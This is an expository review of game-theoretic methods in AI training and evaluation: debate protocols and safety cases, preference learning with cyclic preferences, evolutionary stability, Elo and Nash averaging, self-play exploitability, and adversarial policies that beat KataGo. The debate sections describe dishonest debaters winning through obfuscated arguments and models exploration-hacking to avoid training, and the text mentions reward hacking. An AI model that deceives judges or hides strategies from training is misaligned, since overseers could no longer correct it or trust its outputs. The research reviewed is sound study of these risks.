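Debate training is meant to supervise work that people can't check directly. Two AI systems argue about an answer, a human judges the argument, and the winner earns the reward. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in 2018 and proved that with unlimited computing power and optimal play, the debater with the right answer can win even on problems far too hard for the judge.

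Real debaters have limited computing power, which gives dishonest ones a way to win, using what researchers call an obfuscated argument. Suppose a number is the product of two huge primes, and a dishonest debater claims that it is prime. The debater divides the possible factors into 100 ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. Both debaters can quickly test the number and find that it isn't prime, but neither can work out which range contains a factor. The honest debater therefore knows that the argument contains a mistake but can't point to it.

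*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) no longer requires the honest side to locate the mistake. A prover, Alice, breaks her claim into parts, and an estimator, Bob, gives each part a probability of being true. Alice then picks a part to debate further and bets that Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. In the prime example, Bob can say that one of the 100 claims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. Alice doesn't know which it is either, so she can't find a profitable bet.

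The guarantee requires Alice to have an argument that doesn't depend too delicately on any of its parts. Suppose she claims that most studies find a drug effective, and two-thirds of them do. To overturn the majority, at least a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong, which gives the argument a sensitivity of ρ = 4. If only 50 of 99 studies supported the drug, a single error would overturn the majority, and ρ would be 50.

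Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Alice answers more than 1 − 5ε of questions correctly in every approximate Stackelberg equilibrium. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, Alice commits to a policy and Bob then plays a best response. Covering every such equilibrium is a strength, but the theorem allows only very small departures from exact equilibrium. Each player must stand to gain less than ε/ρ^(d+1) by switching policies, where d is the depth of the debate. For ρ = 4, d = 3 and at least 90 percent correct answers, that limit is 0.02/256, or about 0.00008, in a game with payoffs between −1 and 1. Each further level of depth divides the limit by four. Alice must also have a suitable argument for all but about one question in 12,800.

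The proof shows that a good enough Bob exists, but not that training will find him. It constructs Bob with a procedure that uses the correct answers, which real trainers don't have. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend the two-speed learning discussed earlier, updating Bob several times for each update to Alice so that he stays close to a best response. They add that developers can tell from Alice's average payoff whether training succeeded. That check depends on Bob being close to a best response, because Alice can also score well by lying to a poor estimator.

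*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) makes Bob's task much simpler. He can either show that Alice's argument is too sensitive or pick one of its parts at random to debate further. If she falsely claims that two-thirds of the studies support the drug, at least a quarter of those she counts as supportive must be misreported, so a random pick from them has at least a 1 in 4 chance of being false. If she claims that 50 of 99 do, he wins by pointing out that the argument is too sensitive.

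Honesty is then a dominant strategy for both debaters, meaning it does at least as well as any alternative whatever the opponent does. An honest policy therefore stays optimal while the opponent is still learning, so the prediction depends less on equilibrium. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable. But a dishonest Alice also wins if Bob never catches her, and in that case training doesn't favor honesty. Even when Bob follows the protocol, the guaranteed chance of catching a lie at depth 3 is only 1 in 64 per debate, so training may need many debates to reward honesty reliably.

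### What a debate safety case assumes

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. Its four main claims are that training has reached an approximate global equilibrium, that the agent rarely errs at any such equilibrium, that continued training keeps errors rare during use, and that the company can tolerate the errors that remain.

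Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that little evidence supports the first claim. Diminishing returns from training would suggest that neither debater can improve by small changes, but they wouldn't rule out a much better strategy that requires larger ones. Efficient algorithms exist for games small enough to write out as tables, but Buhl and colleagues consider this weak evidence about neural networks. Their main worry is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training can't reinforce them. To rule this out, developers would need evidence that no untried strategy would earn much more reward, and the paper calls the lack of a reliable method "a major gap." One test it proposes is to freeze Alice, keep training Bob and see whether her reward falls, much as Timbers and colleagues train a challenger against a frozen policy.

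The sketch also does not yet include evidence that small errors in a debate leave its outcome unchanged. Buhl and colleagues conclude that nobody can currently make a strong safety argument this way. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes alignment safety cases more broadly for departing from the practice of established safety-critical industries, where engineers use a safety case to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life.

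Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) object in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that most debate theory assumes a known judge and so leaves out learning. In their model, the debaters have to learn from verdicts how the judge decides. They construct cases in which opposed debaters can't learn the right answers, but cooperating debaters can after a fixed number of mistakes. An equilibrium of the debate game may therefore have the right property even though debaters who train by opposing each other can't reach it.

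They also find that wrong verdicts can cause disproportionately many mistakes. For any constant d above 1, cooperating debaters can learn some problems with d mistakes if the judge is always right, but k wrong verdicts force them to make a number of mistakes proportional to d × k. In ordinary online learning, the error rate can instead fall toward the rate of wrong labels. The finding challenges Buhl and colleagues' expectation that random judging errors will cancel out over training.

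Debate may still help before anyone can show that it reaches equilibrium. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that debate reduced reward hacking in models trained on AI feedback, but left tasks without automatic scoring to future work.

### Preferences that go in circles

Developers often train language models on people's choices between pairs of responses. The standard method fits a reward score to these choices and trains the model to raise it. But as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out, preferences can form cycles. Suppose three equally large groups of users rank three responses like this:

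| Users | Favorite | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | A | B | C |
| Second group | B | C | A |
| Third group | C | A | B |

Two-thirds of users prefer response A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. No score can represent this, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. No single response is best either, since each loses to another.

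*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) treats the problem as a game between two policies, in which the policy with the preferred response wins. In this example, the equilibrium is to give each response a third of the time, as in rock-paper-scissors. A model that does this wins half the time against any of the three, counting a tie as half a win. Penalizing the model for departing from its starting policy makes the equilibrium unique. The paper also gives an algorithm whose latest policy converges to that equilibrium. This is the best argument so far for predicting from equilibria, but the convergence proof only covers policies that are simple tables of probabilities, not neural networks.

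A policy guaranteed to win at least half the time can still leave many users dissatisfied. If 51 percent of users prefer one response and 49 percent another, the equilibrium policy without the penalty always gives the response the majority prefers. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) argues that preparing for a worst-case opponent may be too pessimistic an objective for a model that generates text.

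*Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (Cai and Zheng, 2026) considers a model that offers k responses and lets the user choose. In the 51–49 example, drawing more samples from the two-player equilibrium doesn't help, because they are all the same. Cai and Zheng therefore propose a game with k + 1 players, in which a player wins if the user prefers its response to all the others. With three players who each give the majority's response with probability p, that response wins with probability 0.51(1 − p)² and the minority's with probability 0.49p². These are equal when p is about 0.505. Two samples from this policy include the favorite response of about 75 percent of users, compared with 51 percent for two samples from the two-player equilibrium.

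In general, k samples from an equilibrium policy shared by all players win at least k/(k + 1) of the time against any single response. This is because each of k + 1 players using that policy wins at most 1/(k + 1) of the time, and at equilibrium none of them can win more often by switching to another policy.

But not every equilibrium has this property. Suppose two of the three players always give one response and the third always gives the other. The first two never win, but neither could win by switching alone, because it would then match the third player. Sampling repeatedly from any one of these policies gives the same response every time. Training a single policy against copies of itself avoids such equilibria, since all the players then have the same policy.

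Convergence is harder to establish. Cai and Zheng report no general guarantee that self-play reaches equilibrium in these games when there are more than two players. They prove that if gradient ascent converges, it converges to an equilibrium in which all players use the same policy. For a broad class of preferences, they also recast the search for a good policy as a two-player zero-sum game, in which learning converges.

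*Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (2025) proposes a different game, where a policy competes against a population of opponents, and reports that the two-player equilibrium guarantees carry over. Cai and Zheng reply that each player's payoff in that game is its average win rate against the others, so the two-player solution is already an equilibrium and the extra players add no theoretical advantage. They acknowledge that training against diverse opponents works better in practice but no longer solves the original game.

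### Are conditional guarantees enough?

A critic can accept all of these theorems and still doubt the predictions, because each theorem describes only what happens if training gets close enough to equilibrium. The Self-RedTeam proof, for example, would be just as valid if training never came near equilibrium. The impossibility theorems discussed earlier rule out a general guarantee that it will.

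Defenders can reply that developers need convergence only in the game they choose. Developers can choose a two-player zero-sum game, as in Self-RedTeam and debate, and then train new challengers to test how close the result is to an equilibrium. Knowing the equilibria is useful even before that test, because if they are bad, a system could get worse as it learns to play better. Buhl and colleagues also argue that checking whether a model has passed up reward is a better-defined problem than checking whether it is scheming, and that a safety case can combine this evidence with other arguments.

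This reply is more convincing for designing training than for forecasting what competition will produce. A forecaster who predicts that AI systems from rival companies will seek power can't choose the game those systems play, so they have to show that power-seeking occurs at every equilibrium the systems are likely to reach. Rivals often play general-sum games with several equilibria that involve different behavior.

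## The case for predicting from success relative to a population

A forecaster who can't choose the game can still ask which behaviors do better than the alternatives now in use. This evolutionary view builds on the pressure argument, so it doesn't need an optimum to exist or learning to converge. But a prediction has to name a population to be complete and testable, as in "bluffing will spread among players who fold too often."

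A population in this sense can be many learners or just one. Bouteiller, Soma and Beltrame (2024) explain in *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* that a group in which 90 percent of members always cooperate looks, to a randomly chosen partner, like a single policy that cooperates 90 percent of the time. The replicator equation can therefore describe either.

### More reward for each learner, less for all

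Consider a Prisoner's Dilemma in which two cooperators earn 3 each and two defectors earn 1 each, while a defector who meets a cooperator earns 5 and leaves the cooperator with 0. If a share x of the population cooperates, a cooperator earns 3x on average and a defector earns 5x + (1 − x) = 1 + 4x. Defectors are always ahead, by 1 + x. The replicator equation becomes

dx/dt = −x (1 − x)(1 + x)

and the average payoff is 1 + 3x − x². Starting from 90 percent cooperators, the population changes like this:

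| Time | Cooperators | A cooperator earns | A defector earns | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 2.70 | 4.60 | 2.89 |
| 1 | 60% | 1.81 | 3.42 | 2.45 |
| 2 | 27% | 0.81 | 2.08 | 1.73 |
| 3 | 10% | 0.31 | 1.41 | 1.30 |
| 5 | 1% | 0.04 | 1.06 | 1.04 |

Selection favors the behavior with the higher payoff at every moment, yet the average payoff falls toward 1. If one percent of the population switches from cooperation to defection at the start, each of those learners gains 1.9, which raises the average by 0.019. But everyone now meets slightly fewer cooperators, which lowers the average by 0.031. The replicator equation accounts only for the first effect.

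Neural networks can follow the same path. Rudd-Jones, Pérez-Ortiz and Musolesi (2026), in *An Agent-Centric Dynamical Systems Perspective on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained pairs of deep Q-networks on a game with these payoffs. When the networks chose actions by a softmax rule, play concentrated near mutual defection, although some starting points led elsewhere. When they mostly took the highest-rated action and occasionally a random one, learning settled at one of two points. So the equation is a reasonable first guess for such learners, but how they explore can change the outcome.

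### Strategies that resist invasion

The evolutionary counterpart of an equilibrium is an evolutionarily stable strategy, a concept that John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced in 1973. Let u(x, y) be the payoff to a player who uses x against y. A strategy x is evolutionarily stable if, for every other strategy y, either

u(x, x) > u(y, x),

or those two payoffs are equal and u(x, y) > u(y, y). A rare newcomer who plays y mostly meets players of x, so the first comparison usually decides whether y spreads. If it is a tie, the rare meetings with other newcomers decide.

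Defection is evolutionarily stable in the Prisoner's Dilemma because a lone cooperator among defectors earns 0, while the defectors earn 1 against each other. No strategy is evolutionarily stable in rock-paper-scissors. Even the uniform mix earns only as much as a newcomer who always plays rock, whether the opponent plays the mix or rock, so selection doesn't drive the newcomer out.

The Hawk-Dove game is closer to the worry about power-seeking. Two doves share a resource and earn 1 each. A hawk takes all of it from a dove, so the hawk earns 2 and the dove earns 0. Two hawks fight and earn a negative amount f each. Hawks do better than doves while they are rare and worse once they are common. The two do equally well when the share of hawks is 1/(1 − f). If f = −1, half the population are hawks and everyone earns 1/2 on average, compared with 1 in a population of only doves. If f = −3, only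 a quarter are hawks. In this model, whether trained systems will seize resources depends on how many others already do and how much they lose by fighting.

How would a forecaster find such a strategy in a richer setting? Metz, Mylius and Diekmann (2008), in *When does evolution optimize?*, write a strategy's long-run growth rate as ρ(X, E), where X is the strategy and E is everything outside the individual that affects it, including the strategies of others. Their procedure has four steps:

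1. For each environment, find the strategy that grows fastest in it.
2. For each strategy, work out the environment that results when everyone uses it.
3. Look for a strategy that grows fastest in the environment it creates.
4. Check that evolution leads to that strategy from a wide range of starting points.

The usual definition of evolutionary stability covers only the first three. Metz and colleagues think it should have included the fourth, since a strategy that would resist invasion is not a useful prediction if populations rarely reach it.

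### When selection maximizes something

Sometimes a forecaster can skip this procedure and find the strategy with the highest score on some fixed scale. Metz and colleagues prove exactly when this works. There must be a function ψ of strategies and a function φ of environments such that

sign ρ(X, E) = sign [ ψ(X) + φ(E) ]

Each strategy has a fixed score, and a single number summarizes the whole environment and sets a threshold. A rare strategy becomes more common if its score exceeds that threshold, so selection can only move toward higher scores.

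The Prisoner's Dilemma meets this condition. Suppose the population defects with probability q and a newcomer defects with probability q′. The newcomer earns (q′ − q)(2 − q) more than the average. The second factor is always positive, so the newcomer spreads whenever q′ is larger than q. Selection therefore maximizes a fixed quantity here, the probability of defecting. Like the game's potential, this isn't something the players want to maximize.

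Rock-paper-scissors fails the condition, because each move spreads in a population of the move it beats, and no fixed scores can represent a cycle.

Kisdi and Geritz (2016) describe the same class of models as those in which all environmental feedback acts through a single variable that always pushes growth in the same direction. Suppose trading programs all profit from one price gap, g. A program earns a × g − c, so it survives as long as the gap is larger than c/a. Each new type that can survive on a smaller gap narrows the gap further, until the others can no longer survive. Selection therefore minimizes c/a, leaving the smallest gap on which any program can survive. If the programs also traded on a second, unrelated gap, one number would no longer describe their environment, and there might be no measure that selection always increases.

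Feedback this simple is probably rare when learners affect one another in several ways. Rohr and Loeuille (2022) report that, according to recent work in ecology, evolution rarely optimizes.

### Ratings that depend on who is rated

If success is relative, developers need a way to score a whole population, and the usual choice is Elo, the rating system from chess. Elo gives each player i a number rᵢ and predicts that i beats j with probability

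10^(rᵢ/400) / (10^(rᵢ/400) + 10^(rⱼ/400))

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) shows that Elo ratings fail to predict who wins in rock-paper-scissors. Rock, paper and scissors all get the same rating, so Elo predicts an even chance in every match, although paper always beats rock.

Copies of a player make Elo's predictions even worse. If a second rock player joins the population and everyone plays everyone else equally often, paper now has two opponents it beats. Its rating rises to about 92 points above rock's, while the rating of scissors falls to about 92 points below rock's. Elo then predicts that paper beats scissors 74 percent of the time, although paper always loses to scissors and neither player has changed.

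Elo can reproduce a set of results exactly only if the odds multiply along every chain of players. If A beats B at odds of 2 to 1 and B beats C at 2 to 1, then A has to beat C at 4 to 1. Balduzzi and colleagues found three real Go programs that break this rule, two versions of AlphaGo and an older program called Zen:

| Match | Actual win rate | Elo's prediction | Prediction with a cyclic term |
|---|---|---|---|
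| AlphaGo with value network beats AlphaGo with policy network | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| AlphaGo with policy network beats Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen beats AlphaGo with value network | 60% | 42% | 55% |

The last column comes from splitting the results into a transitive part, which ratings can express, and a cyclic part, which they can't. Suppose A beats B by 3 points, B beats C by 3, and A and C draw. Each player's rating is its average margin against all three players, with its margin against itself counted as 0. The ratings are 1 for A, 0 for B and −1 for C.

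| Match | Actual margin | Difference in ratings | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | +3 | +1 | +2 |
| B against C | +3 | +1 | +2 |
| C against A | 0 | −2 | +2 |

The remainder is a pure game of rock-paper-scissors. The same method works for win rates, with the logarithm of the odds as the margin. In 2019 Balduzzi and different co-authors applied this split to training. In a cyclic game, each new policy can beat its predecessor without making progress, so they suggested training a wider variety of policies for such games instead of a single stronger one.

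### Scoring a population by its own equilibrium

Balduzzi and colleagues propose Nash averaging as a replacement for Elo. It uses a zero-sum game in which two people each pick a program from the population, and the person whose program beats the other's wins. The equilibrium of this game is a mix of programs, and each program's score is its average result against that mix. If there are several equilibria, the method uses the one that spreads its choices most evenly, which *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) proves is unique.

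In rock-paper-scissors, the mix is a third each of rock, paper and scissors, and every move scores 0. If a second rock player is added, each of the two rocks gets a sixth, and all the scores stay at 0, as *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) notes. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) warns that versions for games with many players and mixed interests don't guarantee this protection against copies.

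Nash averaging also discards a lot of information. Every program in the equilibrium mix scores 0, so the method can't rank them. If one program beats each of the others 51 percent of the time, it gets all the weight, and results against the rest of the population don't affect any program's score.

α-Rank, which Shayegan Omidshafiei and colleagues introduced in 2019, ranks strategies by simulating evolution. Everyone in a population starts with the same strategy, and now and then one member tries another. A better strategy usually takes over, and the parameter α controls how reliably. A strategy's rank depends on how much of the time the population spends using it. In rock-paper-scissors that is a third for each move, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma it is almost all for defection. The method works with any number of players and any payoffs, because it never has to find a Nash equilibrium.

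DeepMind had already based a training method on the same idea of relative success. AlphaStar, its program for the strategy game *StarCraft II*, reached the level of the best human players in 2019 after training in a league. The league's main agents trained against current and past members, playing more often against those that beat them. Other members, called exploiters, trained only to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole. An exploiter could be a poor player in general and still be useful, because training against it could fix a flaw in the main agents that their usual opponents never exploited.

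### A map of possible improvements

When selection is very strong, the process behind α-Rank follows a diagram called the preference graph, which anyone can draw from a table of payoffs:

1. Draw a point for each combination of the players' actions.
2. Connect two points if they differ in only one player's action.
3. Aim the arrow at the combination in which that player earns more.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two arrows lead away from mutual cooperation, and all paths end at mutual defection. Sink equilibria, such as the six-step loop in Shapley's game, are sets of points on this graph where following the arrows can lead from any point to every other but never out of the set. A computer can find all of them in little more time than it takes to read the payoffs, while finding a Nash equilibrium may take impossibly long. This speed makes sink equilibria the newest candidate for predicting where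 learning settles.

Earlier work had shown that every attractor of the replicator equation contains at least one sink equilibrium. Researchers hoped that each attractor contained exactly one. Biggar and Papadimitriou disproved this, along with a stronger conjecture about the exact shape of the attractors.

The three-player counterexample contains a smaller game that works like a lamp with three switches, one for each player. The lamp is on when an odd number of switches are up, and each player earns 1 while it is on. If all the switches are down, any player gains by flipping their switch up, and then nobody gains by flipping another. The arrows therefore never lead from "all down" to "all up".

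Learners who adjust gradually can get from "all down" to "all up" because they all change their probabilities at the same time. If each chooses "up" with probability w, then "up" earns (1 − 2w)² more than "down", which is never negative. So w rises to 1/2 and stops there, but any further increase, however small, makes it continue to "all up". In the full game, "all down" and "all up" belong to different sink equilibria, so one attractor contains both. A similar but subtler construction works for two players.

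Biggar and Papadimitriou also give a condition under which the match does hold in two-player games. It concerns every block of two actions per player in which exactly three of the four combinations belong to the sink equilibrium. In each such block, the gains from moving into the combination diagonally opposite the missing one must at least equal the gains from moving out of it. In Shapley's game, one such block has both firms choosing red or green. The missing combination has the copier in green and the trendsetter in red, so the opposite one has the copier in red and the trendsetter in green. The trendsetter gains 1 by moving into it and the copier gains 1 by moving out, so the gains are equal and the condition holds.

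All two-player zero-sum games also meet the condition. The method is most useful when it rules out some combinations, but in these games it can rule out none. In rock-paper-scissors, the arrows connect all nine combinations, so the sink equilibrium is the entire game.

### Two hundred thousand learners

In evolutionary models, individuals usually keep one strategy for life. *Sociodynamics of Reinforcement Learning* (Bouteiller et al., 2026) instead simulated 200,000 individuals who learn. At each step, every individual played one round with a randomly assigned partner and then adjusted its own probabilities. Some populations learned by ordinary policy gradients and others by LOLA, in which each learner assumes that its opponent is about to take an ordinary learning step and accounts for how its own behavior affects that step.

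| Game | Ordinary policy gradients | LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | Everyone hunts hare | Everyone hunts stag |
| Hawk-Dove | Mostly near-pure hawks and near-pure doves | The same, but the population average takes longer to settle |
| Rock-paper-scissors | Three equal groups, each playing almost only one move | Everyone plays the uniform mix |

In the stag hunt, the two learning rules led to opposite outcomes even though the game and the starting population were the same. Predicting the outcome therefore requires knowing how the other learners learn, as well as what they currently do. In mixed populations, enough LOLA learners could shift the ordinary ones toward hunting stag.

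In the Hawk-Dove result, the population as a whole played hawk about as often as the mixed equilibrium requires, but hardly any individual played it at that rate. An evaluator who tested one system from such a population would probably conclude that training produces hawks, or that it produces doves, depending on which system was tested. The match with equilibrium also depended on random pairing. Bouteiller and colleagues point out that if the same two learners always met, each pair would end up with one hawk and one dove, so half the population would be hawks however large the penalty for fighting.

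These are one-round games between strangers, so they leave out reputation and retaliation, which could matter a great deal for systems that interact repeatedly.

### Copies that succeed or fail together

Selection can also act on copies of a single system, for example when a company keeps the versions that did well and drops the rest. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) model this in *Alignment by Socialization*. Each copy either completes its task or follows a rule of conduct that conflicts with it. In 80 percent of generations the environment rewards the task, and in the other 20 percent it rewards good conduct. All copies face the same conditions in a given generation, and only those that chose the rewarded action leave copies of their own. If each of them leaves two, the results are:

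| Share of copies that choose the task | Average chance of reward | Long-run growth per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 80% | 68% | 21% |
| 90% | 74% | 16% |
| 100% | 80% | Extinct the first time conduct is what counts |

A copy maximizes its chance of reward by always choosing the task, but a group of copies that all do this dies out. The group that grows fastest chooses each action as often as the environment rewards it. So "selection favors success" does not imply "selection produces reward maximizers". This result depends on the copies sharing the same conditions. If each copy faced independent conditions, always choosing the task would be best for the group too. If conditions were shared only half the time, the group would do best by choosing the task 88 percent of the time.

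Brennan and colleagues then compare ways to resolve the conflict between the two goals. A system that gives the goals fixed weights becomes more likely to break a rule as the task becomes more valuable, even where people never reward breaking it. A system that learns from experience how often each action earns a reward can avoid this. They call this kind of learning "socialization" when people supply the rewards.

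They also ask how long socialization lasts if the system later trains in a setting that rewards only task performance. Suppose the system has met a situation n times and people rewarded good conduct every time. The system then needs about n contrary experiences before it breaks the rule more often than not, but a first violation becomes likely after only about 1.2√n. For n = 1,000, a first violation becomes likely after about 37 contrary experiences, while breaking the rule more often than not takes about 1,000.

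Experiments with small neural networks partly support the model. Networks that learned to predict which action the environment would reward, and kept training on their whole history, came close to the ideal proportions. After about 21 contrary experiences per situation, they broke the rule 12 percent of the time. Similar networks that trained only on the newest example broke it more than 97 percent of the time after three or four such experiences. Networks that learned to repeat their own rewarded actions moved toward always choosing whichever action was rewarded more often, the policy that leads to extinction in the model.

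The rule a developer uses inside each copy can therefore work against what selection among copies favors. Brennan and colleagues haven't tested this on language models, and they note that the best policy changes if unsuccessful copies sometimes survive. Their copies also don't compete with each other, since the rewards come from outside. So the model shows how selection can diverge from reward maximization even without rivals, but it doesn't cover cases where one system's success changes which behavior is rewarded in the others.

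### Opponents outside the population

All of these scores and predictions depend on who is in the population. If it contains only rock and paper players, paper always beats rock, gets the highest Elo rating, receives all the weight in Nash averaging and is evolutionarily stable. A scissors player who joins will beat paper every time, but no analysis of the matches between rock and paper could have revealed that.

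Real evaluations have the same gap on a larger scale. *Mastering Multi-Drone Volleyball through Hierarchical Co-Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses Nash averaging to build a reference opponent from ten saved policies, six of which come from the training method under test. A high win rate against that opponent is good evidence of how well a team will do against those ten policies and similar ones, but much weaker evidence of how it will do against a team that plays differently from all of them.

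Exploiters like AlphaStar's narrow the gap because they search for the missing opponents. But an exploiter that finds none may only have been too weak or searched the wrong strategies. Go programs far stronger than any human have lost to opponents trained specifically to beat them.

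## How close self-play comes to unexploitable play

Predictions based on equilibria are only useful if training gets near an equilibrium. In two-player zero-sum games, researchers can check this by measuring exploitability, the amount a worst-case opponent can win. They can calculate it exactly in games with millions of distinguishable situations, but in a game the size of Go they can only find a lower bound. So far, self-play has looked much better where exploitability was calculated exactly than where researchers had only a lower bound.

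### Calculating the worst case

A computer can find a frozen policy's worst-case opponent by working backward from the end of the game. Hidden information complicates this, because the opponent must choose the same action in all positions it can't tell apart. The calculation therefore weights those positions by how often the frozen policy leads to them.

Suppose two players each roll a six-sided die in secret. The frozen policy always announces "there is a six" when it has one, and makes the same announcement as a bluff on a tenth of its other rolls. The challenger hears the announcement and has no six. A true announcement happens 1/6 of the time and a bluff 5/6 × 1/10 = 1/12 of the time, so one announcement in three is a bluff. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, challenging the announcement earns 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3 on average. The challenger should do so if every other move earns less. Choosing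 the move with the highest average payoff in every situation, working from the last to the first, gives the best reply to the frozen policy.

Rudolph and colleagues wrote a fast version of this calculation for five games. One is Liar's Dice, a bluffing game like the example. The other four are versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex in which players can't see each other's moves. In Hex, players try to connect opposite edges of a board. The largest of the five games has 29 billion states and 27 million situations that a player can distinguish, compared with 936 such situations in the small poker game that most earlier work used. The program takes about 30 to 90 seconds per policy because it stores each player's possible sequences of moves instead of the full game tree, which is about 1,000 times larger.

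### Seven thousand training runs

Many researchers had believed that ordinary policy-gradient methods fail in games with hidden information because the policies cycle instead of converging. They therefore built neural-network versions of algorithms with convergence guarantees, such as fictitious play, double oracle, and counterfactual regret minimization. In double oracle, each new policy is a best response to an equilibrium among the stored policies. Counterfactual regret minimization reduces regret separately at each decision.

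Rudolph and colleagues compared one method from each of these families, plus R-NaD, a method developed for the board game Stratego, with three ordinary policy-gradient methods. They tried 50 settings for each of the seven methods, with three runs per setting in each game. They then ran the best five settings for each method in each game ten more times, for a total of 7,000 runs.

The policy-gradient methods did best overall and were roughly equal to one another. The fictitious-play method and R-NaD sometimes matched them but usually did worse. The double-oracle method, PSRO, often produced policies that were almost as exploitable as possible, as these figures for two of the games show:

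| Game | Magnetic mirror descent (policy gradient) | PSRO, median setting | Discounted regret minimization, without a neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | about 0.14 | 0.99 | 0.0004 |
| Abrupt Dark Hex | about 0.20 | 1 | 0.0010 |

The policy-gradient figures come from a separate check that used approximate exploitability, so the true values may be higher. A score of 0.14 means a worst-case opponent wins 14 more games per hundred than it loses. A policy with that score is strong for a neural network, but it is more than a hundred times as exploitable as the policy from the method in the last column. That method keeps a separate entry for every situation, which is impossible in very large games.

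Rudolph and colleagues say they haven't shown that policy gradients are generally as good as the alternatives. Four of their five games resemble one another, they tested only one version of each game-theoretic approach, and they stopped every run at 10 million steps, when the policies still seemed to be improving. Even so, the results are good evidence against the view that ordinary self-play has to cycle in these games.

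### How regularization stops the cycling

Regularization penalizes a policy for moving too far from some reference policy. In magnetic mirror descent, each update chooses the policy π that maximizes

E[ q(a) ] − α KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) KL(π, πₜ)

Here q(a) is what action a earns against the current opponent, πₜ is the current policy, and KL measures how far apart two policies are. The middle term pulls the policy toward a fixed reference ρ, with strength α, and the last term keeps the step small. If ρ is the uniform mix, the solution is

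new π(a) ∝ [ πₜ(a) e^(η q(a)) ]^(1/(1 + αη))

With α = 0, this is multiplicative weights, under which the policy spirals outward in rock-paper-scissors. A positive α makes the exponent smaller than 1, which flattens the policy slightly at every step.

For a policy that plays rock-paper-scissors against its current copy, we can calculate which effect is stronger. Near the uniform mix, each update multiplies the policy's distance from that mix by

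√(1 + η²/3) / (1 + αη)

With η = 0.1 and no regularization, the distance grows by about 0.17 percent per step. With regularization at α = 0.05, the policy spirals inward and the distance shrinks by about 0.33 percent per step, so less than 4 percent of it remains after 1,000 steps. The regularization must be strong enough for the step size. With η = 1 and the same α, the distance would grow by about 10 percent per step.

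Regularization also has a drawback, because it keeps pushing the policy toward randomness after the cycling stops. In rock-paper-scissors this does no harm, because the equilibrium is the uniform mix. In other games, the policy settles some way from equilibrium. In a one-round game with n actions, its exploitability can then be as high as α ln n, because a player would sacrifice up to that much reward to be more random. For nine actions and α = 0.05, the limit is about 0.11. Reducing α during training lowers the limit, but if α falls too quickly, the cycling can return.

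This may explain why earlier researchers got poor results from ordinary policy gradients. These methods usually include an entropy bonus, a reward for randomness that works much like the pull toward the uniform mix. Rudolph and colleagues found the lowest average exploitability with bonuses between 0.05 and 0.2, but the defaults in seven popular libraries range from 0 to 0.01. Those defaults suit a single learner, which usually doesn't need to be unpredictable.

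### An opponent trained to beat KataGo

Go is too large for exact calculation, so researchers train a challenger instead, much as Timbers and colleagues did. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained one against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. KataGo learns by self-play and searches ahead before each move. Its search is usually measured in "visits", the number of positions it examines.

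The challenger won more than 97 percent of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, where KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. It still won 72 percent when KataGo used 10 million visits per move. Training the challenger took less than 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

The challenger plays Go poorly, but it beats KataGo by exploiting a particular mistake: KataGo doesn't detect that a large ring of its own stones is in danger. Other superhuman Go programs have the same weakness, and human experts have learned to exploit it without a computer's help. The results form a cycle in which KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, amateurs beat the challenger, and the challenger beats KataGo. Wang and colleagues contrast this with an earlier argument that games like Go become more transitive as players improve, so that the stronger player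 reliably wins.

If the challenger plays both colors equally often, a 97 percent win rate means that KataGo's exploitability is at least 0.97 − 0.03 = 0.94, out of a maximum of 1. That number is less informative than it looks, because every Go program that always gives the same reply to the same position probably scores 1. Under rules that exclude draws, one side has a winning strategy from the first move, although nobody knows what it is. Such a program's exploitability is therefore 0 if it never loses from a winning position and 1 if some opponent can make it do so. It is more useful to ask how much effort it takes to find a winning strategy against a program, and whether its developers can fix the weakness.

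### Three defenses

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defenses. The first came from KataGo's developer, who had set a small share of self-play games to start from positions that exposed the weakness. The second was an arms race, in which a defender and an attacker took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its representation of the board from small neighborhoods, with a transformer, the kind of network used in language models.

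| Defended program | Attacker | Visits used by the defender | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Adapted from an earlier attacker | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Adapted again | 65,536 | 56% |
| Defender after nine rounds | Attacker from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Defender after nine rounds | New attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Defender after nine rounds | The same new attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
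| Transformer program | Adapted from the original attacker | 65,536 | 78% |

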